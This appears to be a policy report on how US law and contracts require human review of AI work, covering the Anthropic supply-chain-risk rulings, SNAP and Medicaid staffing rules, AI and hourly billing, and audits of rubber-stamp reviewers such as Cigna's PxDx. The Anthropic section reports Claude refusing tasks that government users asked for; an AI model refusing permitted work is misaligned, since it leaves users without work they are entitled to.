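| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary | Yes, because this law does not require a bad motive |
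| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, it retaliated against a critic | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, and any error in the advance notice was harmless |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority applied this to Anthropic because the company trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges noted such restrictions had more than once stopped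 Claude from doing what government users asked.

The courts also gave different weight to the same technical facts. Judge Rita Lin in California relied on evidence that a delivered model does not change and that the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. She also found that one series of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention happened because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the models the Department would need later, which Anthropic would also train. The Department would depend on Anthropic for those models in the same way that a buyer depends on any AI developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

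Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought "manipulate" should mean deliberate subversion because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is a persuasive prediction of how suppliers will behave. A company that risks only one contract can afford to defend a safety limit, but few could afford to lose every customer that sells to the military. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic submitted evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

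In the Department's defense, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. An elected government, unlike Anthropic, also answers to voters for how it fights. These are good reasons for the Department to buy from someone else, but they do not explain why companies with no role in Claude's military use should have had to stop dealing with Anthropic.

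The D.C. Circuit's decision kept the designation under the 2018 law in force as of November. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the California court's final order permanently blocks the measures challenged there but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Law360). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

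Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put its limits back into military contracts. Lin accepted that the Department may choose its suppliers, so it can buy from a company that permits every lawful use. Agencies can use their purchasing power to demand human oversight, but the Department used it to insist that Anthropic remove a limit, and Anthropic lost money by refusing.

### Food aid and Medicaid

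OMB's memoranda cover federal agencies, but states decide who qualifies for food aid and Medicaid. The federal government influences those decisions through the conditions it attaches to its grants.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) provides roughly $100 billion in food aid a year. Section 11 of the Food and Nutrition Act requires the state personnel who certify households as eligible to be "employed in accordance with the current standards for a Merit System". A merit system hires and promotes people for their ability and protects them from political pressure. Department of Agriculture regulations add that volunteers and others who are not state employees may not interview or certify applicants, with exceptions for disasters and some other cases.

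The rule that now limits the use of AI was already a barrier to privatization in the 1990s. In 1997 the Clinton administration refused to let Texas hand eligibility decisions for food stamps and Medicaid to private companies. Texas lost no federal money, because the federal government objected before the state had signed a contract. Indiana later outsourced much of its welfare administration to a group led by IBM but left the final eligibility decisions to state employees. The state canceled the contract in 2009 because the system worked so badly. Documents were lost and calls went unanswered before cases reached the state employees, and their final decisions could not make up for those failures.

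Software is not "personnel", so a state would struggle to justify a SNAP system that certified households on its own. In its January 2024 guidance on advanced automation, the Department of Agriculture reminded states that the merit-staff rule still applied when they used bots and AI. States can automate data entry and the comparison of an applicant's income with payroll records. But the law does not specify how long the employee must spend on a case, so an employee who approves a page of software recommendations may satisfy the rule without checking much. The Department can waive many SNAP requirements for pilot projects, and some members of Congress have proposed letting states use contractors when applications surge.

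Medicaid similarly lets a state agency delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency with merit-based staffing, which excludes private companies. But federal regulations also require states to renew a person's coverage from data they already have whenever they can, without asking for paperwork. Many states do this by computer, with no caseworker looking at the file. An employee may therefore decide on a family's food aid while software renews its Medicaid.

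Automated renewals have produced errors on a larger scale than any single caseworker could. In 2023 CMS discovered that systems in about 30 states were checking eligibility for whole households instead of for each person, so children lost coverage because of their parents' income. The states had to pause some terminations and restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people. CMS found the fault by reviewing how the systems worked, which may be a better way to catch this kind of error than having a caseworker approve each file.

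In both programs, federal officials approve the states' plans, review their operations, and can withhold money from a state that breaks the rules. They rarely withhold it, because the cut would hurt the people the program serves. The financial penalties that states do face in SNAP depend mostly on errors. Each state re-examines a sample of its cases, federal reviewers check part of that sample, and a state with a persistently high error rate can owe money even if merit staff made every decision.

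Congress strengthened that incentive in 2025. From October 2027, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay 5% to 15% of the cost of SNAP benefits, which the federal government had paid in full. Congress also cut the federal share of administrative costs from 50% to 25%, starting in October 2026. That raises the state share of a caseworker's cost from half to three-quarters and gives states a stronger reason to automate, but an inaccurate system could cost them far more than it saves. States must still follow the staffing rule, with less federal money to do so.

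### Instructors in online courses

Federal student aid depends on a similar distinction between people and software. An online course counts as distance education only if it supports "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors. Without that interaction, it is normally a correspondence course, for which students can get less aid. A college loses access to federal aid if more than half of its courses are correspondence courses or at least half of its students are enrolled in them.

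Education Department regulations define an instructor as an individual who meets the qualifications set by the college's accrediting agency. Substantive interaction must involve at least two activities from a list that includes direct instruction, feedback on coursework, answers to questions and group discussion. For the interaction to count as regular, the college must offer it on a predictable schedule and have an instructor monitor each student's progress and step in when needed.

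When the Department issued these definitions in 2020, it explained that a student who works with AI or adaptive software is academically engaged, which matters for other aid rules, but is not interacting with an instructor. Its July 2025 guidance encouraged schools to use federal grants for AI tutoring and other tools, but did not change the definition of an instructor. A college can therefore offer an AI tutor, but it still needs a qualified person to teach.

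The case of an instructor who sends students AI-written feedback is less clear. If the instructor reads the student's essay and corrects the draft, the feedback is reasonably the instructor's own. But an instructor who forwards the draft unread leaves much the same record, and the college's accreditor and auditors may have trouble telling the two apart because they look mainly at course designs, schedules and messages.

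The largest attempt to enforce the rule failed. In 2017 the Education Department's inspector general concluded that Western Governors University, a large online university, had designed many of its courses with too little interaction with instructors, and recommended that the university return $713 million in federal aid. The university lets students progress at their own pace and divides teaching among several kinds of staff, some of whom the auditors did not count as instructors. In 2019 the Department decided not to seek the money, citing the ambiguity of the rules and the university's good-faith efforts to comply. The 2020 definitions removed some of that ambiguity, so a college that replaced its instructors with AI today would have a weaker defense.

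### Should governments regulate AI by buying it?

David Rubenstein's *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) argues that the US government should use its purchasing to promote trustworthy AI. Agencies depend on private companies for much of their AI, so the contract is a natural place to demand transparency and accountability. A large customer can also change what companies offer everyone else, because building one product is often cheaper than building two. Contracts are also quicker to change than statutes, and GSA rewrote its AI clause in about three months.

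In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger worry more about what happens inside agencies. Choices about an algorithm's design can be policy choices, such as how many innocent people a fraud detector may flag for each offender it catches. When an agency treats the system as an ordinary purchase, the vendor may make those choices without the public comment and reasoned explanation that administrative law would require for a regulation. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to bring more expertise and public participation into these decisions, and to buy systems that let staff question the design. A contract clause that only requires an employee's approval would not satisfy them if the employee cannot tell what the system is doing.

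Albert Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Digital Technologies and Public Procurement*, doubts that public buyers can act as gatekeepers. They often lack the technical skill to write and enforce good terms, and having chosen the system, they want it to work. He favors an independent authority to set the requirements and check that they are met.

The evidence from these programs mostly supports the critics. Agencies grade their own compliance with M-25-21, and the Education Department gave up its largest claim under the interaction rule. In 2026 the government pushed hardest for neutrality and unrestricted military use, purchasing terms it wanted for its own reasons. Rubenstein is right that purchasing can change suppliers' behavior quickly, but an agency that controls the terms can use them to weaken oversight as well as strengthen it. The SNAP staffing rule has been more durable, probably because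 Congress put it in a statute, which an agency cannot rewrite when it wants a cheaper system.

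## Billing by the hour when AI does the work

A contract that pays by the hour needs no clause about human oversight, because it pays only for the time a person, such as a lawyer or engineer, spends working. Software can make the work faster, but the client has not agreed to pay for the time it runs.

Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) traces lawyers' time sheets to Reginald Heber Smith of the Boston Legal Aid Society, who from 1913 had attorneys record their work in six-minute units. Hourly billing came later, in the mid-1960s, according to a history cited in *How the Billable Hour Can Survive Generative AI*. Under hourly billing, the fee is proportional to the hours lawyers work, so a tool that saves hours also cuts the fee.

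### A ten-hour task that now takes one

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour for a task that used to take ten hours. AI now does the drafting, and the lawyer spends one hour reviewing the draft. Each hour of the lawyer's time costs the firm $120 in pay and overhead, and the software costs $20 per task.

| Arrangement | Lawyer's hours | Client pays | Firm's costs | Firm's margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
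| Hourly, without AI | 10 | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Hourly, with AI | 1 | $300 | $140 | $160 |
| Fixed fee, unchanged | 1 | $3,000 | $140 | $2,860 |
| Fixed fee, cut by half | 1 | $1,500 | $140 | $1,360 |

Under hourly billing, the client saves $2,700 and the firm loses most of its margin. If the firm had been charging a fixed fee of $3,000 and kept it, the client would save nothing and the firm would earn $1,060 more than before. Any fixed fee between $1,940 and $3,000 leaves both better off than without AI.

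How much the firm loses under hourly billing depends largely on whether it can sell the lawyer's other nine hours. If it can sell them to other clients at the same rate, it earns another $1,620 after costs and ends up only $20 worse off than before, which is the price of the software. A firm that is short of work loses much more. The software is a minor expense either way. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker estimated that firms pay $50 to $350 per attorney each month for AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*. At $300 an hour, even the top of that range is little more than one billed hour.

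The billing method also changes the firm's incentive to review the draft. The review costs the firm $120. An hourly client pays $300 for it, so the firm makes $180. Under a fixed fee, the firm bears the $120 cost and earns nothing extra for the review. Hourly billing therefore rewards a firm for keeping a person involved in the work, but also for reviewing longer than necessary or not using the software at all.

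### What lawyers may charge

Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024 by the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US association of lawyers, addresses these fees. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules, but most states base theirs on the ABA's model. Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the resulting draft. The lawyer in the earlier example may therefore bill one hour, however long the task would have taken without AI.

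The ABA treats software that a firm uses for its work in general as overhead, which the hourly rate already covers. When an outside supplier charges for each use, the firm can pass on the actual cost if the client knows about the charge in advance. Lawyers generally may not bill a client for time spent learning to use AI unless the client asked for that particular tool.

Flat fees caused more disagreement. The ABA warned that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI makes a task much quicker. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, found the limits on hourly fees understandable but the limits on flat fees potentially troubling. The objection has some force, because a lawyer who must give up the savings under both billing methods has little financial reason to adopt AI. But Josten's article appeared on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI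 tools to law firms and would benefit if those firms could keep more of the savings.

Virginia took a more permissive view of fixed fees. Under *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901*, which the Supreme Court of Virginia approved on November 24, 2025, hourly fees must still reflect actual time, but charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is "not per se unreasonable", because time is only one of several factors in a reasonable fee. AI may reduce the labor but increase the skill required, since the lawyer has to know when to use the tool and how to find its errors. The lawyer must still explain the basis of the fee to the client, and may need to explain it more fully if the work took much less time than usual.

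The Daily Record (2025) says Virginia's conclusion differs from the ABA's. The two differ mostly in emphasis, because the ABA says only that such a fee "may be" unreasonable. A Virginia lawyer who charged $3,000 for the one-hour task could still defend the fee more easily than a lawyer in a state that follows the ABA closely. North Carolina's 2024 opinion also allows flat fees for AI-assisted work if the fee is not clearly excessive and the client consents to it.

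### When a court decides the fee

In the United States, each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, but a statute or contract can require the loser to pay the winner's. The judge then decides what the work was worth. New York courts multiply a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate (McKinstry, Howington and Strickland, 2026, *4 Tips For Using AI To Max Fee Awards*). The loser can therefore argue that the winner's lawyers billed an unreasonable number of hours because AI should have saved some of them.

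Flux Drive, which makes equipment for industrial motors, argued in the Tenth Circuit that opposing lawyers had used AI and should have billed less. The company had sued several people over trade secrets, and a Colorado court dismissed three of them because it had no jurisdiction over them. A state law then entitled the three to reasonable legal fees, which the trial court set at $114,663 after examining their lawyers' time records.

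The Tenth Circuit upheld the full award on October 30, 2026. Colliander (2026), in *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan*, reports that the judges accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, but pointed out that lawyers have to verify the cases they cite. Flux Drive had to show that using AI made the hours unreasonable, but it offered no evidence. According to the defendants, Flux Drive could not identify a single inflated entry.

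Such evidence is hard to get, because time records show what a lawyer did and for how long, but not how long the task should have taken with a particular tool. The legal blogger Michael Berman connected the decision to what the scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls the verification-value paradox, the idea that checking AI's output often takes as much time as the AI saved. That may be true of legal research, where a single invented case can lead to sanctions, but it is less plausible for sorting documents, where a lawyer can check a sample.

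A more specific objection might succeed. In a case that did not involve AI, the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld a fee cut from $9,661.11 to $4,830.55. The lawyer had billed 30.7 hours, although much of the brief was irrelevant and the lawyer could copy a substantial part from an earlier appeal. An opponent who could show that software wrote most of a brief might argue that billing many hours for it is just as unreasonable.

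The chances also depend on who has the burden of proof. In New York it is the party asking for fees, as McKinstry and colleagues note. In bankruptcy cases the judge must approve the fees of the bankrupt estate's lawyers and can reduce them even if nobody objects. *Reimagining “Reasonableness” Under Section 330(a) in a World of Technology* discusses when these lawyers should turn to AI first and how that choice should affect a reasonable fee.

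*AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) describes an English Patents Court case in which the judge did not accept AI's expected savings as a reason to cut a party's budget for disclosing documents. In another case, two tenants in their seventies who could not afford a lawyer borrowed money for an AI research subscription at £124 a month. They won their appeal against a housing association, and in November 2026 the High Court let them recover the full £1,488 for the subscription from the association as a separate cost, but substantially reduced their claim for their own time.

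### Labor-hour contracts with the government

Federal agencies also buy work by the hour. Under a time-and-materials contract, the agency pays fixed hourly rates for labor and the actual cost of materials. A labor-hour contract is the same except that the supplier provides no materials. Both have stricter rules about who does the work than a lawyer's hourly billing does.

The contract lists labor categories, such as "senior software engineer", each with an hourly rate and usually minimum education and experience requirements. The rate covers wages, overhead and profit. Employees record their hours for each contract daily, and the supplier bills the hours in each category at that category's rate. Under the standard payment clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the supplier must be able to support its invoice with these daily records and proof that the employees met the requirements.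 The agency does not have to pay for hours worked by employees who did not meet them, unless the contracting officer has authorized it.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits military suppliers, also makes unannounced visits known as floor checks. Its auditors find employees at work, ask what they are doing and compare the answers with the time sheets. This lets an auditor confirm that a person exists and is working on the right contract, which Medicare cannot confirm from a claim form. The auditor learns much less about how well an engineer reviews code that an AI agent wrote.

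The payment clause was written for employees and does not mention AI agents. Under its ordinary wording, an agent's running time does not fit a labor category, because an agent is not an employee and has no degree or years of experience. GSA's proposed AI clause does little to settle how to charge for an agent's work. If an engineer spends one hour reviewing what an agent produced, the supplier can bill one hour. Depending on the contract, it may also be able to recover the cost of the software through its overhead or as a material. If the engineer would once have needed ten hours to do the same work, billing for ten hours would be a false claim.

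In 2018 Northrop Grumman agreed to pay $27.45 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act that it had billed the Air Force for hours its employees had not worked. The case did not involve AI, but the same law would apply to a supplier that entered an AI agent's work on an engineer's time sheet.

Hourly billing is also a problem when one engineer supervises several agents at once. If the agents spend an hour working on three contracts, the engineer has still worked only one hour, and the supplier has to divide it among the three. The ABA similarly advised lawyers in 1993 that they may not bill two clients for the same hour.

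The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long warned that time-and-materials contracts offer "no positive profit incentive to the contractor for cost control or labor efficiency". An agency must therefore explain in writing why no other type of contract is suitable, set a ceiling price and monitor the work. These precautions are meant to stop contractors from using too many hours, but they do little to encourage them to replace billable hours with software.

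### How far fixed fees have spread

Colliander reports that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have told their law firms that bills should fall as AI takes over routine work, and some clients began writing AI discounts into their requests for bids in 2026. Large clients usually also give their lawyers billing guidelines, which set conditions for payment. Clients use these guidelines to dictate how lawyers record their time, and can also use them to refuse payment for clerical tasks or to specify who must do the work.

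Clients can get a discount, set stricter guidelines or change firms and still pay by the hour. Thomson Reuters describes clients moving work from large firms that charge more than $1,000 an hour to smaller ones that average around $600. A fixed fee is a bigger change. Leaders of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright have called fixed and other alternative fees a "viable win-win", according to Bloomberg Government. A commentator in Wisconsin Law Journal expected more pressure for such fees because clients want prices to reflect claimed efficiencies.

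A 2026 Thomson Reuters report on the US legal market found that 90% of legal spending still went through hourly arrangements. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reported in August that firms still billed mostly by the hour after spending record sums on AI. Firms have also protected their income by charging separate "AI technology fees" and expecting junior lawyers to fill the hours they save with more complex work, according to LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4*. Firms may also be slow to drop hourly billing because they could lose money on a fixed fee if a case takes longer than they expected.

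The government's preference for fixed prices predates generative AI. In 2025, GSA pressed the largest consulting firms to cut their prices and propose contracts that pay for results. But a supplier paid a fixed price may still have to count hours. Under a "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contract, the agency pays a set amount for a set quantity of work, usually measured in labor hours. A supplier that let AI do most of that work might deliver a good report without providing the amount of labor it promised.

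### Human review under a fixed fee

An ordinary fixed fee pays for a finished product, such as a contract or a piece of software, whether or not a person checks it. Outcome-based payment in medicine does not require human review either. In both cases, any such requirement has to come from something other than the payment method.

Lawyers' duty to check AI's work comes mainly from professional and court rules, which apply whatever the client pays. Since June 1, 2026, Part 161 of the New York court rules has required lawyers who use AI to prepare a filing to carefully review it for invented cases and other fabricated material. By signing the filing, a lawyer certifies that they have done this review, and a lawyer who hasn't may face sanctions. The Tenth Circuit has proposed a similar rule that would require lawyers to certify that a person checked the citations, quotations and legal analysis,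 according to Colliander. In February 2026, the court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side $1,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

These rules are direct regulation, and they are strongest where a judge or an opponent is likely to look up the citations. Much legal work never reaches a court. Lawyers who do that work still have duties of competence and supervision, but the ABA concluded in Opinion 512 that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding its summaries accurate.

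A client who wants more than that has to put it in the contract. A fixed-price agreement can name the people who must do the work, or require a qualified person to review it. Without time sheets, though, the client would need some other evidence that the review took place.

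## Testing whether the required reviewer really reviews

When a payment rule requires a person to review an AI's work, the payer usually gets a signature, but a clinician can sign a record without opening it. To find out whether the signer examined the work, an auditor needs other evidence, either from the computer system the signer used or from a test.

### Four measures of review

Four measures can help to separate a real review from a nominal sign-off, though each has a weakness.

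| Measure | Where it comes from | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Logs of when the reviewer opened and signed each case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the case | An open window does not prove that anyone was reading |
| Cases signed per day | Billing records or signature logs | A workload that nobody could examine properly | Some cases are quick, and one payer sees only part of the workload |
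| Share of outputs changed | A comparison of the software's draft with the signed version | A reviewer who never disagrees | Good software needs few changes |
| Planted errors caught | Cases with known mistakes, mixed in with the reviewer's work | How many errors the reviewer catches | Reviewers may take more care during a test |

The share of outputs changed is easy to misread, because it depends on the software as well as the reviewer. Leaving aside changes to answers that were already right:

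Share corrected = software's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

The correction rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who catches half the errors of software that is wrong in 2% of cases corrects 1% of the output, as does one who catches every error of software that is wrong in 1% of cases. A record with no corrections is more informative if it is long enough. A reviewer who corrects 1% of cases on average has a 37% chance of correcting none in a run of 100, but less than a 1% chance in a run of 500.

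Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the tester knows how many there are. A reviewer who catches 28 of 40 has a measured catch rate of 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Errors in the test should be as rare as they are in ordinary work, because a test with many errors will make reviewers look more vigilant than they are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

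### Who must review an insurer's refusal

Refusals of health coverage are a hard test for a review requirement, because the insurer employs the reviewer and usually saves money when the reviewer agrees to refuse. In Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private plans to cover people who would otherwise be in the traditional program. The regulation that FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025 requires a physician or another suitable health professional to review a plan's decision before the plan refuses a service as medically unnecessary. The reviewer needs a current license and enough expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The requirement applies only to refusals, so a plan may let software approve requests without human review.

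CMS explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. Plans may use them to help make decisions, but an algorithm does not comply if it relies on a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history" and the physician's recommendations or notes, according to AAMC, the association of American medical schools. Dobson traces this to a separate regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(c), which requires plans to base medical necessity decisions on the patient's own circumstances. For example, software may predict how long a patient will need a nursing home, but the plan cannot end coverage just because the predicted date has arrived. Someone must assess the patient's condition first, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

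The Biden administration had proposed further rules on AI, including a ban on discriminating against patients when using it. Patil and Graham report in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage Omits Some Prior* that CMS left them out of its final rule in April 2025. The requirement for a professional's review remained, but it sets no minimum time for the review and no test of the reviewer's work.

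Human review has not prevented wrong denials. According to Undark (2026), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2022 that more than one in ten of the denials it examined were of requests that apparently met the coverage rules. Its staff had re-examined the files of a sample of cases, which takes longer than reading logs but also measures whether the decisions were right. Undark adds that plans overturned 81% of the denials that people appealed in 2024. That figure is a less reliable guide to denials in general, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and can send new evidence when they do.

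Several states have passed laws on the same subject. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and insurers must let regulators inspect the software. Texas went further in 2025 and barred automated systems from making such refusals even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

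Arizona's wording comes closest to requiring an examination, though a regulator would still have to prove that a medical director had not done one. These laws are direct regulation, and they reach only some patients because federal law largely prevents states from applying them to Medicare Advantage or to self-funded employer health plans.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 CMS brought a similar review requirement to traditional Medicare, where doctors rarely need approval in advance. In its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot, technology companies use AI to review requests for more than a dozen services, including epidural steroid injections and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

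The companies may approve requests automatically, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. A provider can still treat the patient without asking for approval in advance, but a clinician then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The companies earn money from refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for refusing a request starts from Medicare's average spending on the service in that region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the accuracy and timeliness of the company's decisions. A company can earn only one payment per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it must pay to process every resubmission. It earns nothing if the patient or provider wins an appeal.

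These terms make a careless refusal less profitable, but mainly when someone challenges it. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, found that low scores for quality reduce the payments by only 5% to 10%. A refusal that earns $100 for a company with good scores would still earn $90 to $95 for a company with low scores. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, which is a much stronger threat if the company believes CMS will do it.

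According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes a letter in which CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". A blank letter is a poor sign, since a clinician who had studied the request should have been able to give a reason for refusing it. But Hanson points out that CMS's letters to the companies do not establish that patients lost care they needed. In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was finished.

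Figures from Texas give a rough idea of how often the first answer changes. About 62% of requests there are approved at first submission, rising to 84% after physician review at Cohere Health, the company that handles them (PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*). More than half of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved later. If Cohere's physicians reached a different answer from the same documents, they often overruled the software. But doctors can send more documents when they resubmit, and Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to include, so better paperwork probably accounts for some of the change.

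The pilot reduced treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett in JAMA that compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first half of 2026. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use did not change significantly for services that CMS had planned to include but never did, which suggests that the pilot caused the drop. The effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the procedures patients did not receive would have been wasteful.

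None of these results includes the time a clinician spends on each refusal or how often clinicians reject the software's recommendation. CMS audits the companies and could ask for both.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained and reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for particular tests and procedures, and a computer flagged claims that did not match the list. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

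Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Two others refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's law.

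Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. That is a fair point about treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill.

The savings depended on quick sign-offs. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would lead to more than 17,800 additional refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. At that price, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing the claims properly. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the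 system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list of diagnoses was sound, a doctor's review would have changed few decisions.

The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician, is evidence that the list could be wrong. Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer eventually found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently read the file and still did not correct the mistake. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx refusal.

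Cigna members filed a class action in a federal court in California in 2023, arguing that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require (The Hospitalist). In March 2025 the court let part of the case proceed, including claims that Cigna had broken the terms of its own plans, which required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary.

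### Physicians who signed reports without reading the images

Federal prosecutors have used similar computer records against physicians. The clearest case is that of Rajashakher Reddy, a Georgia radiologist whose company read X-rays and other scans remotely for hospitals without full-time radiologists. According to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011), non-physician technicians looked at most of the images and wrote the reports between May 2007 and January 2008. Reddy signed the reports without viewing the images, or had employees sign them with his password.

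Computer records at trial showed that Reddy signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times, so he could have looked at the images for only about 8% of the reports. Dozens of reports were signed electronically in his name while he was on airplanes without internet access. When the government demanded the viewing records, Reddy told employees to destroy them and produce false ones showing that he had viewed the images himself. Employees described these instructions to the jury.

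The jury convicted Reddy on 32 counts of fraud and obstruction of justice and acquitted him on five others. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, fined him $15,000 and ordered him to pay $919,000 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011).

The number of reports Reddy signed would not have been enough to convict him. He signed about 290 a day, counting weekends, or one about every two minutes in a ten-hour day. That is a very heavy workload, but most of the images were X-rays, and a defense lawyer could have argued that a fast radiologist could manage it. The viewing records were much harder to dispute.

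The Radiology Group, also based in Atlanta, paid $3.1 million to settle a federal lawsuit over reports that unlicensed workers in India had prepared. One of its radiologists issued more than 100,000 reports and often approved reports on CT scans in less than 30 seconds, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A CT scan can contain hundreds of images, so 30 seconds is very little time to check a scan. Unlike Reddy, though, this radiologist may have opened the scans. Because the company settled, no jury had to decide how short a review can be and still count as one.

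Patients can die when nobody qualified reads their images. A federal judge sentenced Rafael Chikvashvili, the owner of a portable X-ray company in Maryland, to 10 years in prison for a fraud that included X-rays no radiologist had reviewed. AuntMinnie's *Md. x-ray provider sentenced to 10 years for fraud* reports that the fraud led to patients' deaths and cost Medicare and Medicaid more than $6 million.

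In the two Atlanta cases, other people did the work the physician was supposed to do, and in Reddy's case they could testify about it. A physician who signs reports drafted by AI doesn't need such helpers, so computer logs are more likely to be the only evidence. Prosecutors would also find it harder to pursue a physician who glances at every image for a few seconds and accepts the draft than one who never opens the images.

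### Experiments on people who check software

Even a physician who looks at every image may not catch the software's mistakes. In a 2004 study that Mousa describes, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with prompts from computer-aided detection software and found about half of the cancers. Another group read the same films without the prompts and found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because readers assumed an unmarked film was clean.

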